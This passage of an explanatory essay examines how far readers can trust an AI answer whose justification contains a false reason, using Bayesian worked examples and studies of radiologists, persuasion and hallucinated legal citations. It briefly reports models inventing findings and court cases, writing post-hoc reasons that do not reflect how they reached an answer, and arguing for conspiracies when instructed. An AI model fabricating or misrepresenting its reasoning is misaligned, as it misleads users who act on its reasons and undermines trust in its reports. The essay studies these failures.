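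Later evidence, including Gekhman and colleagues' tests of Gemini, supports the same conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had GPT-4 diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. When it reasoned step by step, it got 16 diagnoses right and four wrong. It gave faulty explanations for all four wrong diagnoses and for some of the correct ones.

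### From a fault to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right once the reader has found a fault in its justification. Suppose that a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and that faults appear in 20% of the justifications for right answers and 65% of those for wrong ones. These rates are assumptions, chosen to be close to what Savage and colleagues found. In 1,000 replies there would be:

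| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty justification | 160 | 130 | 290 |
| Clean justification | 640 | 70 | 710 |

The probabilities are therefore

P(right | fault) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.20) = 0.16/0.29 ≈ 55%

P(right | no fault) = (0.80 × 0.80) / (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20) = 0.64/0.71 ≈ 90%

A fault lowers the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 55%, so the answer is still more likely right than wrong. This result is fairly sensitive to the assumed rates. If only 11% of the right answers had faults, the most that Savage and colleagues' average would allow, the chance would fall to 40% instead of 55%.

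A reader who discards every reply with a fault would lose 160 right answers to avoid 130 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as doing without a right one, as it usually would with a drug dose. In a pub quiz, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, the reader should keep the answer.

The starting figure matters even more. With the same fault rates, the results for models of different accuracy are:

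| Answers that are right overall | Right if the justification has a fault | Right if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 70% |
| 80% | 55% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

The overall figure should be the model's accuracy on similar questions. A current model would almost never fail to identify a whale as a mammal, so the bottom row applies, and an invented survey is hardly any reason to doubt the answer. If the same model invented a survey while answering an obscure question about whale anatomy, the top row might be a better guide.

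### When the estimate fails

The 90% applies to justifications that have no faults, but a reader only knows that they have not found any. Suppose that they notice half of all faults, whether the answer is right or wrong. They would then find one in 10% of the justifications for right answers and 32.5% of those for wrong ones. When they find nothing, the chance that the answer is right is

(0.90 × 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.675 × 0.20) ≈ 84%

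For a reader who never notices a fault, it remains at 80%, however convincing the justification looks.

A false claim is also a weaker warning when nearly every justification contains one, as can easily happen when justifications are long. If 90% of right answers and 98% of wrong ones came with at least one false claim, finding one would lower the chance that the answer is right from 80% to only 79%. The reader would learn more by checking whether the answer depends on the false claim. If it does, the argument fails. A false claim in a part that the answer never uses, like most of the errors that Lee and colleagues traced, is much weaker evidence against the answer.

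Some faults are only slips. In one of their prompts, Savage and colleagues wrote a sample rationale to show GPT-4 how to reason with probabilities. The patient in the example has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack. The rationale raises the probability of this syndrome step by step, but the last step gives the probability of a heart attack instead. The rationale then concludes with the correct diagnosis. A strict grader would count this as a false reason for a right answer, but a doctor would probably ignore the error.

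A reader who treats each fault in an explanation as separate evidence can underestimate the chance that the answer is right. If the reader applied the 20% and 65% rates once for an invented survey and again for the survey's invented result, the estimated chance of a right answer would fall to about 27%. But a survey that doesn't exist can't have a true result, so the second fault adds almost no evidence, and 55% remains the better estimate.

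The estimate also assumes that a model's justifications are more likely to contain faults when its answer is wrong. This may not be true if the model reaches its answer in some other way and then writes reasons to fit it, as in Anthropic's hint tests. In the extreme case, faults would appear in 20% of justifications for right answers and 20% of those for wrong answers. The chance that an answer was right would then be 80% whether or not its justification had a fault.

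### One false reason as evidence about the model

People often distrust a witness entirely after catching a single lie, but it is less clear that readers should treat a language model the same way. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus compares chatbots with more familiar sources of information and argues that they pose a new challenge for readers deciding what to believe.

An invented reason is weaker grounds for doubting a model's other claims than for doubting a person's. A zoologist who made up a survey about whales would be dishonest or very careless, and colleagues would have good reason to doubt the rest of that zoologist's work. But the theory of rare facts suggests that a model can reliably give a fact that appears in thousands of documents and still invent the details around it.

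A false reason is better evidence about the model's other reasons. Suppose that a reader is using an unfamiliar model and thinks it equally likely to be a careful one, with faults in 5% of its justifications, or a careless one, with faults in 40%. The first justification they check contains a fault. The chance that they have the careless model is now

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 89%

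and the chance of a fault in the next justification has risen from 22.5% to about 36%. The reader should therefore check the model's reasons more often, even if they continue to believe its answers to easy questions. A reader who already knew the model's fault rate from a large test would learn very little from one more example.

### Readers follow explanations of right and wrong answers

These calculations describe what a careful reader could conclude, but experiments show that real readers often respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its quality.

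Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and replies from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Each participant saw different kinds of replies.

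Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is a particular problem when the reasons are false, since a follow-up question is one of the easier ways to expose them.

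Participants relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they treated contradictions as a sign that a reply was unreliable. Readers can find a contradiction without knowing the subject, which is unusual among faults. The whale reply does not contradict itself, so a reader would not get this warning.

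### The radiology experiment

Experts should be more likely to notice a bad reason. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients that GPT-4 had diagnosed. The cases came from an image-puzzle series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

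The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 had no help from a model. Another 24 saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct any of GPT-4's mistakes.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gain was 5.0 points for the group that saw a diagnosis with little explanation and 2.5 points for the group that saw the list, and neither gain was statistically significant.

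Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped the radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong. Their figures on how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this. For the list, the figures count matches with GPT-4's first choice.

| What the radiologists saw | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
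|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses much less often with step-by-step reasoning than with a list of five diagnoses. But those who saw little or no explanation also followed wrong diagnoses less than a third of the time, so the reasoning does not seem to have given much extra help in rejecting them. The list may have been a bad format, perhaps because, as Spitzer and colleagues suggest, seeing five diagnoses makes it harder to think of another.

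The results for correct diagnoses are the most relevant to false reasons. When GPT-4 gave a correct diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was sound and 94.0% if it was faulty. In the faulty cases, they may have recognised the condition in the scan and ignored GPT-4's reasoning, or they may have read the reasoning and accepted it. The experiment recorded their diagnoses, which do not show which of these happened.

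The small difference between 90.8% and 94.0% does not show that faults increase trust, because the sound and faulty explanations belonged to different patients, and some conditions are easier to recognise than others. In the other two formats, radiologists followed correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was faulty, by about 9 and 13 percentage points.

The overall gain from step-by-step reasoning is also somewhat uncertain. GPT-4 itself made 16 correct diagnoses in that format and 15 when it gave little explanation, though an analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the step-by-step format. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, but this also removed the cases where the format could have mattered most. GPT-4 alone was more accurate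 than any of the four groups, so radiologists could have improved their results by agreeing with it more often, even if they learned nothing from its reasons.

### Why readers miss false reasons

Readers may miss a false reason because nothing in the text looks wrong. In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise his paper on poetry and environmental change. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the summary included a finding that poetry improves memory by 27%. The study analysed poems that people had written in community workshops. It did not look at memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in it. Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper, and he points out that a precise figure makes a sentence feel checked.

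False arguments can also be about as persuasive as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it.

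The false arguments in these experiments supported doubtful conclusions, so the results don't show how people treat a false reason for a right answer, but they show that a reader's trust in a model can rise while the model is misleading them. However, arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so.

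A friendly tone may increase trust in false information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the information made them more sceptical. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that it had 477 participants, only about half of whom used the fact-checking tools.

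In contrast, *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt, 2025), a study of 606 people, found that neither human-like language nor expressions of uncertainty significantly changed trust. The evidence on tone is therefore mixed. If expressions of uncertainty make little difference, adding "I may be wrong" to a false reason would not protect readers much.

Wrong advice can also make people more confident. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, with 3,132 participants in total. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants who received wrong advice from an AI gave a third as many correct answers as those without it, but were more than twice as confident. Few people remember such details,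 so participants were unusually dependent on the advice. The radiologists, who had scans to look at, rejected most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses unless they saw the list.

### Whether a right answer with a false reason is still useful

If readers can check an answer in some other way, they may not need the model's reasons at all. Suppose that a separate check passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. In the earlier example, an answer with a faulty justification had a 55% chance of being right and one with a clean justification had 90%. After passing the check, their chances are

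faulty justification: (0.95 × 160) / (0.95 × 160 + 0.10 × 130) ≈ 92%

clean justification: (0.95 × 640) / (0.95 × 640 + 0.10 × 70) ≈ 99%

The check shrinks the gap from 35 percentage points to about 7. On this view, a false reason is a nuisance, and a reader who rejected the answer because of it would lose something useful. The argument depends on the check being separate from the model that gave the answer, and a second model trained on much the same web text could easily share the first one's mistakes.

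The opposing view is that people often use the reason itself, because they act on it, learn from it or have to review it. Ye and Durrett warned against relying on this technology in practice, partly because fluent explanations look convincing and can lead users to believe wrong answers. Savage and colleagues are more optimistic and propose that doctors read a model's rationale to judge whether to trust its diagnosis, though they add that a sound rationale does not guarantee a right answer. If doctors use a rationale this way, it matters a good deal whether the rationale is true.

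#### A medical case

A sample question in Savage and colleagues' study describes a 55-year-old man with a dry cough and severe chest pain two months after a heart attack. The doctor hears a scratching sound over the heart, and an electrocardiogram shows widespread changes. His level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is normal. The diagnosis is Dressler syndrome.

Suppose a model gives this diagnosis but writes that the man's troponin is raised. His doctor has the laboratory result and can see that the claim is false. The scratching sound, the tracing and the recent heart attack still support the diagnosis, so the doctor can accept it and ignore the false reason. The radiologists could similarly compare GPT-4's diagnosis with the scan.

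The same explanation is more dangerous for someone without the laboratory result. Raised troponin suggests new damage to the heart muscle, so a colleague who took over the patient's care and read only this explanation might start treating the patient for a second heart attack. A medical student might learn to expect raised troponin in Dressler syndrome and doubt the diagnosis in the next patient whose level is normal. A reviewer who read the rationale without the question, as the physicians in Savage and colleagues' study did, would miss the error. For their proposal to work here, the doctor would need to compare the rationale with the patient's record, which would take some of the time the model was supposed to save.

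#### A legal case

Kim and colleagues gave some of their think-aloud participants legal questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. For most households the answer is no, because since 2016 state law has allowed them to keep up to 110 gallons in two barrels. Suppose a model correctly answers "no" but cites a court case that does not exist. A resident who looks up the rule on the state's website doesn't need the case, and what they may do doesn't depend on it.

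Now suppose the model gives a different false reason, that Colorado has abolished all limits on collecting rainwater. The answer is still "no", but a resident who believes the reason might install a 500-gallon tank, which the household rule does not allow. The resident needs to know the limit before buying a tank, so they would have to check the reason as well as the answer.

Reasons can be especially important in a court filing. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes a lawyer who got into trouble in 2023 after using ChatGPT to research a legal brief. ChatGPT had cited cases that did not exist. A brief's argument rests largely on statutes and earlier decisions, so an invented case gives the judge no reason to accept the brief's conclusion, even if that conclusion is correct.

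The lawyer could have discovered the problem fairly quickly by looking up each case. Repairing the brief would take longer, because the lawyer would have to find and read real decisions that support the same conclusion. If there are none, the conclusion itself may be wrong, or at least much harder to defend. When the lawyer does not check, the judge and the opposing side have to search for decisions that do not exist.
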